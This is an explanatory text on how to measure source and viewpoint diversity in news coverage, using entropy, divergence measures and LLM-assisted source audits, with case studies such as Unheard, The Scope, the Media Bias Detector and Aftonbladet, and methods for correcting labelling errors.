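Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, applied this measure to web traffic in 77 countries. They identified 215 owners of news sites in the UK and only 26 in Türkiye, but traffic was more concentrated in the UK because the BBC had 40% of it. Their figures work out at about 5.3 effective owners in the UK and 7.4 in Türkiye. The higher figure doesn't mean Turkish readers get more independent news, because they counted all of a country's state-controlled outlets as one owner, while private owners who defer to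 the same government would count separately.

The effective number can also describe the outlets that a search tool shows its users. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked three search engines and four LLMs about 1,901 news events in nine countries, and based their measure on how often different answers drew on the same outlets. The measure therefore describes variety across all answers, not what one person sees. An LLM that cited the same five outlets in every answer would have an effective number of 5. One that cited a single outlet per answer, drawn evenly from a pool of 100, would score about 100, even though each reader saw only one outlet.

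For questions in English about a single country, all four LLMs drew on a narrower range of outlets than the search engines. Results in local languages were mixed, with Grok drawing on a wider range than the search engines. When people searched from their own country in its main language, an average of 41.3% of the outlets in search engine results were domestic, and the LLMs' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The LLMs included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024, so current tools may do better or worse.

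### Distance from a target

Entropy and the Simpson index both treat an equal split as ideal. An outlet with a different aim needs to compare its coverage with a target, such as the share of the population that holds each view. If tᵢ is the target share and qᵢ is the outlet's actual share, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is:

KL = Σ tᵢ log₂(tᵢ / qᵢ)

The score is zero when the coverage matches the target exactly, and it rises as they move apart. Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to keep the school-cleaning company, 20% want a new company, 10% want the council to hire its own cleaners, and 10% want to wait for the March inspection. Sorted by these four views, in this order, outlet A's quotes again split 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and outlet B's split 25% each. For the inverse target, one can divide 1 by each view's share among residents and rescale the results to add up to 100%, which gives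 about 6%, 19%, 37.5% and 37.5%.

| Target | Distance of A | Distance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective (60, 20, 10, 10) | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Equal (25, 25, 25, 25) | 0.62 | 0 |
| Inverse (about 6, 19, 37.5, 37.5) | 1.38 | 0.24 |

Outlet A is much closer to public opinion, and Outlet B is closer to the other two targets. The quotes are the same in every row, so the choice of target determines which outlet looks better.

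The formula breaks down if an outlet never quotes one of the views in the target, because it then divides by zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both the target and the coverage with m, the average of the two:

JS = ½ KL(t, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and lies between 0 and 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) uses it and gives more weight to stories near the top of a list, which readers are more likely to see. *Quantifying time-dependent Media Agenda and Public Opinion by topic modeling* (2018) uses its square root, which has the mathematical properties of a true distance.

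Both divergences treat categories as unrelated. Suppose an outlet quotes no strong opponents of a plan but quotes extra mild opponents. Its score is as bad as if the extra quotes had come from supporters, provided the numbers are the same.

Finding a reflective target is also hard, because few towns survey residents about cleaning contracts. The 2020 paper by Vrijenhoek and colleagues uses the pool of articles available to the recommender as a stand-in for society. That works for testing whether a recommender distorts what the newsroom produced. But if the newsroom has ignored a view, the view is missing from the pool, and recommendations that leave it out can still get a perfect score.

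Vrijenhoek and colleagues let each media organisation choose its model, since they consider none inherently better. This is reasonable, but it allows an outlet to count its quotes first and then pick a target it already meets. Publishing the target before counting would prevent this.

Some outlets already have a target in their mission. The Scope, a Boston news site based at a university, aims to amplify overlooked voices. Bhargava, Hadjis and Heckman found in *A Case Study in an A.I.-Assisted Content Audit* that 57% of the people The Scope quoted were women. They saw this as a corrective to the usual dominance of men, although it would be a small imbalance if the target were equal shares.

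### Four hard cases

A varied set of sources can all express the same viewpoint. If 25 officials, 25 business people, 25 experts and 25 residents all want to keep the cleaning company, the entropy of the sources is 2 bits and that of the viewpoints is zero. Researchers often count sources anyway because it takes much less work. To count viewpoints, they need a separate list of positions for each issue, and the results don't carry over to other issues. Magin and colleagues compromised by counting only people who expressed an opinion. This excludes a resident who merely describes a dirty classroom, but it still doesn't show whether the four groups agree.

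The diversity formula can give a higher score to coverage with false balance, which makes a well-supported claim and a baseless one look equally credible. Suppose inspectors publish photographs of filthy classrooms, and a blogger claims without evidence that the inspectors staged them. A newspaper that quotes each side ten times creates false balance but scores 1 bit for viewpoints, the maximum for two views. A newspaper that quotes the inspectors 19 times and the blogger once scores only 0.29 bits.

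Changing the target doesn't solve the problem. If 40% of residents believe the blogger, a reflective target gives the claim 40% of the space, while an inverse target gives it more space the fewer people believe it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say in *RADio* that a critical recommender shouldn't promote conspiracy theories, but nothing in the formula identifies them, so a person has to remove them first. Helberger quotes the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn's principle that "everything worth saying shall be said", which requires someone to judge what is worth saying before anyone can count it.

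A partial solution is to measure disagreements about values separately from disagreements about facts. A range of views is useful on whether the council should hire its own cleaners, but a claim that the inspectors staged the photographs needs to be verified. This distinction is harder to apply when the evidence is incomplete. If scientists disagree about whether a cleaning chemical harms children, dropping the minority view too early would make the science look more settled than it is.

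Quote counts also don't measure how the reporter uses the quotes. An article that quotes the blogger ten times to refute him scores the same as one that quotes him as often and takes him seriously.

A story can rightly have only one source. In a first-person account, a cleaner who describes how her manager told her to falsify the logs may be the only person quoted. The story's entropy is zero, but adding a business leader for variety would make it worse. The reporter should still check her claims and ask the company for its response, but for verification and fairness rather than diversity.

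Individual stories also contain too few quotes to measure diversity. If a reporter chose four people at random from outlet B's even mix, the chance of getting one from each group would be only about 9%. Measuring a month of stories makes more sense, as long as nobody treats the monthly target as a quota for each article.

**The number of categories changes the score.** The next table uses the original 100 quotes from each outlet but sorts the people quoted into different categories. In the last row, half of each outlet's officials are councillors and half are police.

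| Categories | Entropy of A | Entropy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Officials; everyone else | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Officials; businesses; experts; residents | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Councillors; police; businesses; experts; residents | 2.06 | 2.25 |

With only two categories, outlet A becomes more diverse than B, because its split of 70 to 30 is more even than B's 25 to 75. Using five categories instead of four raises A's score by half, although it hasn't quoted anyone new. Dividing entropy by its maximum, log₂ of the number of categories, puts every score between 0 and 1, but A's normalised score still rises from 0.68 with four categories to 0.89 with five.

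Carragher and Carley found that concentration was typically 1.3 times as high when they grouped websites by owner instead of counting each site separately. Both groupings are reasonable, since two newspapers with one owner may have different editors but the same budget cuts. A comparison between outlets or years is meaningful only if the categories stay the same, and it is more reliable if the ranking is similar under another reasonable grouping.

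### What an editor can do with the figure

Editors remember striking stories better than routine ones, so a count can correct a false impression of whom their outlet quotes. Each group's share of the quotes is usually more useful than the index. Outlet A's editor can't tell from an entropy of 1.36 which group dominates, because the figure would be the same if 70 of the quotes came from residents. A drop in the index can still prompt an editor to look at the shares, especially when there are dozens of categories to follow.

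Small changes in these percentages are weak evidence that coverage has changed. If outlet A's 100 quotes were a random sample of its coverage, the margin of error on the 70% from officials would be about nine percentage points either way. In practice it would be larger, because quotes come in clusters and one long council story can add ten quotes from officials. A fall to 65% the next month could easily be chance.

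Even with a precise figure, the editor still has to find out why officials dominate. Officials may answer the phone before deadline when residents don't, in which case reporters may need more time or better contacts. Or the council may have spent the month passing its budget, which officials had to explain.

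## Measuring diversity with language models: who is quoted, what is covered and how

To know whether officials dominate an outlet's quotes, someone has to count who is quoted. Counting by hand is slow, and Bhargava and colleagues say that only a small but growing number of news organisations audit their sources. LLMs can now do much of the counting. They can also label each story's topic and how the story treats it, though those labels are harder to check.

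### The steps of a source audit

Suppose an article about the school-cleaning contract contains this passage:

> "The toilets were filthy," said Maria Lopez, whose son attends the school. She said she had complained twice. Council leader Tom Hale said standards had improved. Several parents disagreed. According to an inspection report, cleaners had skipped two classrooms.

A person or a program auditing this article has to do five things:

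1. Find the quotes. Quotation marks give away one of them, but the other four sentences paraphrase a source.
2. Attach a speaker to each quote, which means working out that "she" is Maria Lopez.
3. Merge different names for the same speaker, such as "Ms Lopez" and "the boy's mother" later in the article.
4. Sort the speakers into categories. Lopez is a resident and Hale is an official, but the inspection report could count as an official source or as no source at all.
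5. Count.

The result depends on what the auditor counts:

| Unit | Residents | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotes | 1 (100%) | 0 |
| All statements, with the report as an official source | 3 (60%) | 2 (40%) |
| Named people, once each | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |

All three counts are correct, so a figure like "60% residents" means little until the auditor explains the unit.

Software could do parts of this work, such as matching quotes to speakers, before LLMs. CJR's *Unheard* describes a system that The Guardian trained in 2021. It identified the speaker correctly about 89% of the time when the name was near the quote, but at first it couldn't tell whom a pronoun like "she" referred to. The BBC's Citron, released in 2023, could resolve pronouns, but its overall success rate was only around 60%.

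### Unheard and the war in Afghanistan

Unheard is a joint project of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University and Bette Dam, a journalist who lived and reported in Afghanistan for 15 years. For her doctorate, Dam and her team marked every quote in about 1,500 New York Times and Associated Press articles about the war. They sorted the speakers by hand, separating civilians from the military and people in Afghanistan from those commenting in the United States.

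Nearly 70% of the sources came from elite circles, mostly governments, according to CJR's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits*. Civilians made up a small share and usually appeared as witnesses to violence. Preliminary figures in the earlier post on the project imply a higher share for officials. In that post, American officials were more than 60% of the AP's sources and about half of the Times's, and the rest were predominantly Afghan officials, which would make officials more than 75% of the sources at each outlet. Dam may have changed her categories or refined her count, but neither post explains the difference.

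The project's full collection has more than 70,000 articles, far too many to mark by hand, so the project used the hand-labelled articles as a golden set for testing LLMs. In the first test, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT to find every direct or paraphrased quote and its speaker in 20 randomly chosen articles, ten from each outlet. ChatGPT found 230 of the 251 quotes that Dam had marked, a recall of about 92%. The quotes it missed were often long, convoluted or paraphrased, and tended to come from documents, organisations or unknown sources. One missed quote was an announcement by government-run Kabul TV about a new provincial governor.

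For the second test, which CJR published in November 2025, the team ran seven models on the 20 articles and built a program to score the results. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, each with an F1 score of 94%. The most effective change to the prompt was adding worked examples, such as one showing that a sentence with a single quoted word still counts as a paraphrase.

The 94% is high, but a full audit may not match it, for two reasons. The team kept improving its prompts and describes only one sample of 20 articles, so the final prompt may suit those articles better than others. The 70% figure also depends on sorting speakers into elites and civilians, which the 94% score doesn't measure. A village elder, for example, could be put in the wrong category.

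As with the Spanish plume articles, a script can catch invented quotes but not real ones with the wrong speaker attached.

### Anonymous sources, documents and reasons for quoting someone

LLMs did much worse in a test that required more detail. Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, gave six models 34 news stories containing 557 statements attributed to sources. The models had to find each statement and classify its source as a named person, a named organisation, a document, an anonymous source or an unnamed group. They also had to extract the source's name, title and "justification", meaning the words that explain why the source is in the story. In the school-cleaning article, Lopez's justification is that her son attends the school.

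| Model | Statements found | Right type, among those found | Right justification, among those found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 82% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69% | 79% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 74% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 88% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53% | 85% | 24% |

Gemini found and correctly identified the source type of 63% of statements, the highest share of any model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on recognising source types, but only because that column leaves out the 45% of statements it missed, which were probably the harder ones.

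The models are about two years old, and current ones would surely score higher. The task was also harder than Unheard's, and a program counted a statement as found only if the model's version was close enough in meaning to the human one. The types of error are still useful to know. Early versions of the prompt led models to name the person mentioned in a leaked document as the source, instead of the anonymous leaker. Models missed fewer statements when they searched for one type of source at a time, starting with the hardest.

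Justifications would be valuable in an audit because they separate people reporters quote for their position from those they quote for their experience, which a count of titles can't do. For an air traveller quoted in one test story, Claude's justification gave her home and university but left out that the airline had just bumped her from an overbooked flight, which was why she was in the story.

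Vincent and colleagues ran each story up to five times per model, because the models sometimes included a statement in one run and omitted it in the next, even on the setting meant to make their output most predictable. A newsroom that runs each month's stories only once and then compares two months could mistake some of this variation for a change in its reporting.

### Auditing a small newsroom for $6

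The audit of The Scope, the Boston site mentioned earlier, cost $6 in LLM fees, including development. Bhargava and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo with two prompts, one to extract quotes with each speaker's name and pronoun and one to merge different versions of the same name. The model extracted 5,084 quotes by 1,388 speakers from 654 stories published over almost seven years.

Only 107 of the speakers appeared in more than one story. Boston's mayor, the most quoted, appeared in 31 stories, or just under 5%. Bhargava and colleagues take this as a sign that The Scope reaches many different residents. That's reasonable, but a site that quoted a different official every week would also have a long list of people quoted once. The list would also be longer if "Maria Lopez" and "M. Lopez" were the same person but counted separately. The site's staff could settle this by looking up 50 randomly chosen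 one-time speakers.

The audit also left out 24 stories that weren't in English and 17 that were too long for the software. These are a small part of the total, but the stories in other languages may be among the most relevant for an outlet that wants to amplify overlooked communities.

### How labelling errors change a percentage

Errors in an audit usually don't cancel out. Suppose an outlet quotes 1,000 people, of whom 300 are women, and a tool labels 90% of the women and 90% of the men correctly. It counts 270 of the women but also labels 70 men as women, so it reports 340 women, or 34% instead of 30%. The count is too high because there are more men than women to mislabel.

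Let p be the true share of women, s the share of women whom the tool labels as women, and f the share of men whom it labels as women. The reported share r is then:

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the example, p = (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30, or 30%.

| True share of women | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
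| 30% | 34% |
| 40% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% |

With these error rates, every figure moves towards 50%, so the tool makes an unequal outlet look more equal than it is. It also understates progress. If the newsroom raises its share of women from 30% to 40%, the tool reports a rise of only eight points. Correcting for the same error rates would raise The Scope's reported 57% only slightly, to about 59%.

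To estimate s and f for the formula, people have to check a sample. A simpler method is to check a random sample of the sources and measure the tool's overall error. Suppose reporters check 500 of 100,000 sources and find that 30% are women, while the tool labelled 34% of those 500 as women. The tool overstated the share by four percentage points, so they subtract four points from its figure for all 100,000. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) uses a version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, to correct an LLM's labels for 17.7 million posts.

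Using the tool reduces the margin of error only modestly. With 500 hand-checked sources alone, the margin is about four percentage points. Adding the tool's labels for all 100,000 sources reduces it to just under three. A better tool would reduce it further, but precision depends much more on how many sources people check than on how many the tool labels.

The sample has to be random, because reporters who check only the famous names will find few errors and correct too little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) develops a more elaborate statistical model, but notes that estimates from a random labelled sample need fewer assumptions when the goal is only to measure a share.

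Newsrooms could easily make two other mistakes. One is to correct only the labels of the 500 checked sources. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), this can leave the bias in place, and here it would only change the reported share from 34% to 33.98%. The other is to reuse the four-point correction the next year. If the true share has risen to 40%, the tool would report 42%, and subtracting four points would give 38%.

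Error rates can also differ between groups of stories. A tool might do well on local politics but badly on foreign news, where unfamiliar names are more common. The Twitter study estimated its corrections separately for left-wing and right-wing accounts. An audit that compares a newspaper's sections should likewise estimate corrections separately for each section.

None of this helps if the category is unclear. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that defining the category is still a primary concern when LLMs do the classifying. In a source audit, a doctor at a public hospital could count as an expert, an official or a civilian. If the checkers and the tool both follow a definition the editor wouldn't accept, the correction will be close to zero and the share will still be wrong.

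### Missing civilians more often than officials

The correction above assumes that the tool found all the sources and only mislabelled some. But the tool may also miss sources, and it may miss those from some groups more often than others.

Officials often appear with a full name, a title and a direct quote. A civilian may appear as "residents said the shelling began at dawn". If a set of war stories contains 700 statements from officials and 300 from civilians, and the tool finds 95% of the officials' statements but only 75% of the civilians', officials will make up about 75% of the statements it finds, compared with 70% of those in the stories.

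| | Actual | Found | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 700 | 665 | 75% |
| Civilians | 300 | 225 | 25% |

The tool finds 89% of all statements, but it overstates the share that come from officials because it finds 95% of theirs and only 75% of the rest. To correct this, the auditor divides each group's count by the tool's recall for that group, which gives 665 / 0.95 = 700 statements from officials and 225 / 0.75 = 300 from everyone else.

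Unheard's first test shows how much this could matter. If 70% of the 251 quotes came from officials, there were about 176 official quotes. ChatGPT's results would have put officials at 77% if all 21 missed quotes came from civilians, and at 67% if they all came from officials. Recall would be 92% in both cases. The project's list of typical misses includes paraphrases and unknown sources, which suggests that ChatGPT misses civilians' quotes more often, but the Kabul TV announcement it missed came from the government side. The posts don't break the misses down by type of speaker, which would be the most useful number for judging a future audit.

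To measure recall for each group, someone has to read a sample of complete articles, and the sample must be large if the group is rarely quoted. If civilians supply one statement per article, 20 articles contain only 20 of their statements.

### Guessing gender and ethnicity from names

Audits of gender or ethnicity need information that articles often don't contain, so some tools guess it from names. *Introducing Shamebot3* (Berggren, 2015) describes a bot that scanned Swedish news sites every day for first names and surnames. It looked up each first name in official statistics and counted only names that belong to one gender more than 95% of the time. That rule avoids many wrong guesses, but it also excludes everyone with a unisex name.

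*DIANES* (Shang, Peng and colleagues, 2022), from Santa Clara University, is a plug-in for the publishing software WordPress, with a button that shows reporters the gender and race of the people quoted in a draft. It uses older language software to find direct quotes and their speakers. It then sends the speakers' first names to a commercial service that guesses gender, and guesses race with a model trained on US census surnames.

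Speaker attribution was correct for 92% of quotes in a set of articles about homelessness and 86% in a set from a fake news collection. In published tests, the gender service was 92% accurate on European names. The race model classified 82% of names correctly with two categories, white and non-white, and 81% with six. Errors accumulate across these steps. If the speaker is right 92% of the time, the white or non-white label is right 82% of the time, and the errors are independent, both are right only about 75% of the time.

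An overall accuracy figure also hides which groups a tool misclassifies most. Shang and colleagues report that results for some minority groups were noticeably worse than for the majority because there was less data to train on. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so more training wouldn't let a program tell them apart by surname alone. Suppose 20% of an outlet's sources aren't white, and a tool recognises 60% of them but also mislabels 5% of white sources as non-white. It would put the non-white share at 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16%. An outlet that quotes minorities in proportion to the population could therefore appear to underrepresent them, and its editors couldn't tell why.

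A person's name doesn't determine their gender or ethnicity, so a tool that assigns either to a named source stores a guess about something personal that the source never disclosed. Better accuracy wouldn't answer this objection, which is strongest when the label appears next to an individual's name, as in DIANES's table of quotes. It is weaker for a total across thousands of people, though the tool still has to guess for each person to produce that total.

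Two projects avoided some of this. The Scope's audit used the pronouns in the stories, assuming that reporters had used the ones their sources prefer. It found that 5% of speakers were referred to as "they", a group that guessing gender from names would miss entirely. That figure deserves a manual check, since reporters also use "they" for organisations and groups, and the case study gives no error rate for pronouns. A Norwegian audit of about 8,000 articles, described in Fritt Ord's *Greater diversity among journalists results in greater diversity among sources*, recorded "name origin" instead of ethnicity. This label is narrower and more accurate, since someone with a Pakistani mother and a Norwegian surname does have a Norwegian name.

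The best method is to ask sources about their identity. Journalists at National Public Radio in the US enter details about their sources into a tool called Dex, and The Scope is considering asking sources during interviews. Asking takes work, some people will decline to answer, and it can't be done for old articles or competitors' sources. A newsroom could still ask a few hundred recent sources and use the answers to measure how wrong its name-based figures are.

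### The Media Bias Detector

Counting sources covers only part of what an outlet does. The Media Bias Detector, a public website run mainly by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, tracks which subjects large news outlets put on their homepages and how they write about them. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026), in *The Media Bias Detector*, describe how it works:

1. **Sampling.** Five times a day, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. Eastern Time, software takes a snapshot of each outlet's homepage. It ranks the articles by their distance from the top, the size of the headline and the size of any picture, and keeps the top 20 for labelling. The project started with ten outlets, from HuffPost to Breitbart, and now covers 21.
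2. **Topic.** OpenAI's GPT-4o assigns each article one of 33 topics and one of 162 subtopics.
3. **Lean and tone.** GPT-4o writes a short analysis of the article, then scores it from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican) for political lean, and from −5 to +5 for negative or positive tone. It scores the headline separately. It also labels the article as a report, an analysis or an opinion piece.
4. **Sentences.** GPT-4o labels each sentence as fact, opinion, quote or something in between, and notes which party it mentions.
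5. **Quotes.** GPT-4o extracts direct quotes with the speaker's name, job, affiliation and role in the story, such as expert or spokesperson. It ignores paraphrases because direct quotes are easier to identify reliably.
6. **Events.** Software converts the day's articles into vectors and groups those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. LLMs then add articles that the grouping missed and remove ones that don't belong.

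In *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025), trained people check a random sample of GPT-4o's labels every day. They read the model's answer and judge whether it is sound, instead of labelling the article without seeing that answer. The team chose this method because reasonable people often disagree about lean and tone. This method will catch absurd labels, but a checker who has just read a fluent argument that an article leans Democratic may well accept a score she wouldn't have given herself.

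### How well people and the model agreed

For the 2026 paper, Haider and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which three people labelled the same articles independently of one another. For categories such as topic, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label each of 100 articles as a report or not, and agree on 80. If each labels 70 as reports, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52, which is much less impressive than 80% agreement sounds.

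They used Pearson's correlation for lean and tone, which are scores instead of categories. This correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion.

| Label | Measure | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Kappa | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Subtopic | Kappa | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Political lean | Correlation | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Article tone | Correlation | 0.77 | 0.79 |
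| Report, analysis or opinion | Kappa | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentence type | Kappa | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Sentence tone | Kappa | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Party mentioned in a sentence | Kappa | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Event | Kappa | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On every label, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so replacing it with another human labeller probably wouldn't have made the data more consistent. When Haider and colleagues ran the same prompt five times on 50 articles, scores from different runs correlated at 0.99 for lean and 0.97 for tone. The lean score was identical in all five runs for 35 of the articles.

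Some of the figures make both the model and the people look better than they would on a typical set of articles. The subtopic test used only the 243 articles, out of 512, for which all three people and the model had already chosen the same topic. For lean and tone, the researchers chose 50 articles spread evenly from one extreme to the other. This ensured that the test included strongly partisan articles, but extremes are easier to rank, so the correlation on an ordinary day's news would probably be lower. With only 50 articles, the 95% confidence interval for the model's agreement on lean runs from 0.68 to 0.89, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the model and people.

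### Two findings from 140,000 articles

The first dataset covers more than 140,000 articles that ten outlets featured in 2024. Of the articles on that year's presidential election, more than four times as many focused on the horse race (who was ahead, and by what strategy) as on all policy topics combined.

This finding should hold even if the model mislabelled many articles. Because each article gets only one subtopic, a story about how a tax plan affected the polls has to count as either horse race or policy. If the model labelled a third of all policy stories as horse race and made no mistakes in the other direction, a reported ratio of 80 to 20 would really be 70 to 30, and the horse race would still have more than twice the coverage. But the finding depends on the sample, since homepages tend to show the latest news and a detailed policy article may never reach the top 20.

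The other finding, that headlines leaned more Republican on average than their articles, is less robust. In politics, the articles leaned slightly Democratic while the headlines were effectively neutral.

A headline may have too few words for the model to judge it well. If the model scores such headlines near zero, those above Democratic-leaning articles will look more Republican than the articles even if no editor chose to slant them. Haider and colleagues argue that length can't be the reason because tone shows no such shift on average. Yet their results by topic look much like the effect of length. On cheerful subjects such as sport, headlines were less positive than the articles, and on grim ones such as disasters, they were about as positive or slightly more so. The business and economics articles are better evidence for a real difference, because they were fairly neutral overall while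 their headlines leaned Republican. The validation tests covered articles, sentences and events but not headlines, so a few hundred human labels for headlines would help a lot.

### Why agreement doesn't make a label right

The detector's labels are considered trustworthy because the model agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other. This supports the claim that the model labels as careful people would, but there are three reasons it doesn't show that the labels are right.

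Adding a constant to one set of scores doesn't change its correlation with another. If the model scored every article exactly two points more Republican than people did, the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly. A correlation of 0.80 therefore supports statements like "Fox News leans further right than CNN" much better than statements like "this outlet is neutral".

People and the model may also make the same mistakes. The three people who labelled political lean were doctoral students in communication, and GPT-4o learned from text that may reflect the same assumptions. GPT-4o tends to label articles that support social justice movements as Democratic, even if they mention neither party. Many people would agree with that label, but others would say it confuses a cause with a party. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out bias in both sets of ratings. Recruiting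 labellers from both parties would at least reveal where assumptions differ, whereas adding more labellers with similar training would produce closer agreement based on the same assumptions.

The project's ranking of outlets has some independent support. It closely matches two earlier rankings (R² of 0.95 and 0.98), one of which was based on which outlets people with different politics consume, not on anyone's reading of the articles, so the order of the outlets is unlikely to be an artefact. But the comparison covers at most ten well-known outlets, and placing Breitbart and HuffPost at opposite ends already accounts for much of the match. It doesn't show where neutral lies, either.

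The main problem in measuring bias is that nobody knows what unbiased coverage would look like. If the economy is doing badly, negative articles about it may be accurate. The detector rates The Wall Street Journal as the most neutral of the ten outlets, but Haider and colleagues point out that neutrality can be a bias when the facts favour one side. They also attribute the result partly to the Journal's many business stories, which are less partisan than political ones. The detector therefore reports topic, lean and tone instead of giving outlets a bias score, and leaves users to compare outlets or follow one over time.

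Users may not keep that distinction in mind. Before using the tool, the 150 news consumers in Wang and Haider's 2025 survey were fairly evenly split in their opinions on the Journal's 2024 economic coverage. Afterwards, 101 called it neutral, which the paper describes as the correct answer. Telling people that humans monitored the labels also raised their trust, though the survey didn't test whether that trust was deserved.

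A larger dataset doesn't solve any of these problems. Haider and colleagues argue correctly that random mistakes matter less across thousands of articles, but systematic mistakes don't shrink in the same way. The tool that reports 34% women instead of 30% would do so for a thousand sources or a million.

### What newsrooms changed

Aftonbladet, a Swedish daily with about four million users a day, carried out one of the largest audits of a single newsroom. With the Danish company MediaCatch, it analysed a year of its output, including more than 100,000 articles, 157,000 images, 9,500 videos and 1,300 podcast episodes. The software estimated the age, gender and ethnicity of the people in them. Martin Schori, then the paper's deputy managing editor, reported in *Aftonbladet uses AI to analyse its own diversity and representation* (2024) that men dominated the news coverage and women appeared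 more often in connection with "soft" subjects. He also reported that social media posts were better balanced. He gives no percentages or error rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the gap was or how much of it came from the tool's errors.

Two new tools followed. One is a chatbot that looks for female experts, first in the paper's own lists and then online. The other monitors the gender balance of the front page, though Schori admits it still makes mistakes. In a report from Fojo, a Swedish media institute, Agneta Söderberg Jacobson argues that female experts exist but newsroom routines lead reporters back to the same men. The chatbot addresses this by giving reporters on deadline a name, which they can use much more easily than a percentage. They still have to verify that the expert is real and qualified, especially if the name came from the web.

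Schori also points out that a newsroom controls only part of its figures. An article about a Premier League match will feature at least 22 men, whatever the editor intends. An audit is more useful if it separates the people whom events put in the news, such as players and ministers, from those whom reporters choose, such as experts and passers-by. A newspaper could then set a target for the second group without covering less football.

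At The Scope, the audit found little coverage of several neighbourhoods central to its mission, including Mattapan and Roxbury, and no coverage of transport in some of the poorer areas. The editors planned to send staff there in the next academic year and were considering assigning reporters to neighbourhoods instead of subjects. They also decided to keep their guideline of two to three sources per story. These are sensible responses, but neither The Scope's case study nor Schori's account includes a second audit to show whether coverage changed.

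National figures suggest that the gender balance in news can change, but not automatically. *Fewer women than men in the news*, from the Swedish Gender Equality Agency, reports that women made up 37% of the people in Swedish news in 2025, compared with 26% worldwide. The agency adds that several Swedish newsrooms have reached an even balance through targeted efforts. Those newsrooms wanted to change, so it's hard to know how much the counting contributed.

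The makeup of a newsroom's reporting staff may affect source diversity more than any dashboard does. Bhargava and colleagues think one reason The Scope quotes so many women is that most of its reporters are women, and they cite earlier studies in which female journalists quoted more women. The title of the Norwegian audit goes further and states that diversity among journalists "results in" diversity among sources, which an audit of published articles can't establish. Editors may send women to cover schools and health, where more of the people to interview are women. If so, changing the assignments would affect source diversity as much as changing the staff. Comparing the sources quoted by men and women who cover the same subject would help separate the two explanations.

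Aftonbladet's readership data showed that women read little of its politics coverage. Schori told the Reuters Institute he thought this was probably because of how the paper covered politics, rather than because women disliked the subject. *When the news flow becomes emotionally draining* (Schori, 2025) distinguishes publishing more articles "for women" from building an editorial culture where more women feel at home. A source audit can show whether Aftonbladet's politics stories quote more women than last year, but its reporters would have to ask women why they skip those stories.

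## From machine output to verified fact

Reporters need to check a tool's output, whether a summary, a list of leads or a diversity figure, against evidence from outside the tool. In *DMINR*, MacFarlane, Makri and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 journalists in six large UK newsrooms about how they had found and checked particular facts in their stories. The journalists compared material from many sources to judge its accuracy, authority and credibility, and tended to put their findings together to see which facts kept appearing.

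Repetition is good evidence only if the documents are independent. If three local news sites report that the school-cleaning company passed its March inspection, but all three relied on the company's press release, the reporter has only one piece of evidence, the company's own claim. The inspector's report would be stronger evidence than all three articles.

### Links, second opinions and good explanations

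A link to a source passage shows that a document contains a statement, not that the statement is true. A link to the council minutes is strong evidence that Councillor Reed said she believed the company had falsified its cleaning logs, but very weak evidence that it did. To check the logs, the reporter could compare them with the school's door-entry records or talk to the cleaners who worked those shifts.

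For some claims, a document is the best evidence. A signed contract settles what the contract requires, and approved minutes normally settle how the council voted. So before relying on a link to a document, a reporter has to decide whether her sentence is about the document itself or about events it describes.

Links also help only if people open them. MacFarlane and colleagues gave a prototype search tool to five UK journalists for a week. On average, the journalists looked at lists of articles 4.36 times per session but clicked through to a retrieved item only 0.64 times. We can't infer much about reporters on deadline from five people trying a prototype, but a newsroom could easily log clicks per session for its own tools.

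A second model's agreement is useful to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a second model approves all 900 correct claims and 20 of the wrong ones. Only 2.2% of the 920 approved claims are wrong. But if the second model shares most of the first one's mistakes and approves 80 of the wrong claims, 8.2% of the approved claims are wrong, barely better than the original 10%. The reporter can't tell how many mistakes the models share without checking some of the approved claims herself. And because both models read the same meeting minutes, their agreement can't reveal a mistake in the minutes.

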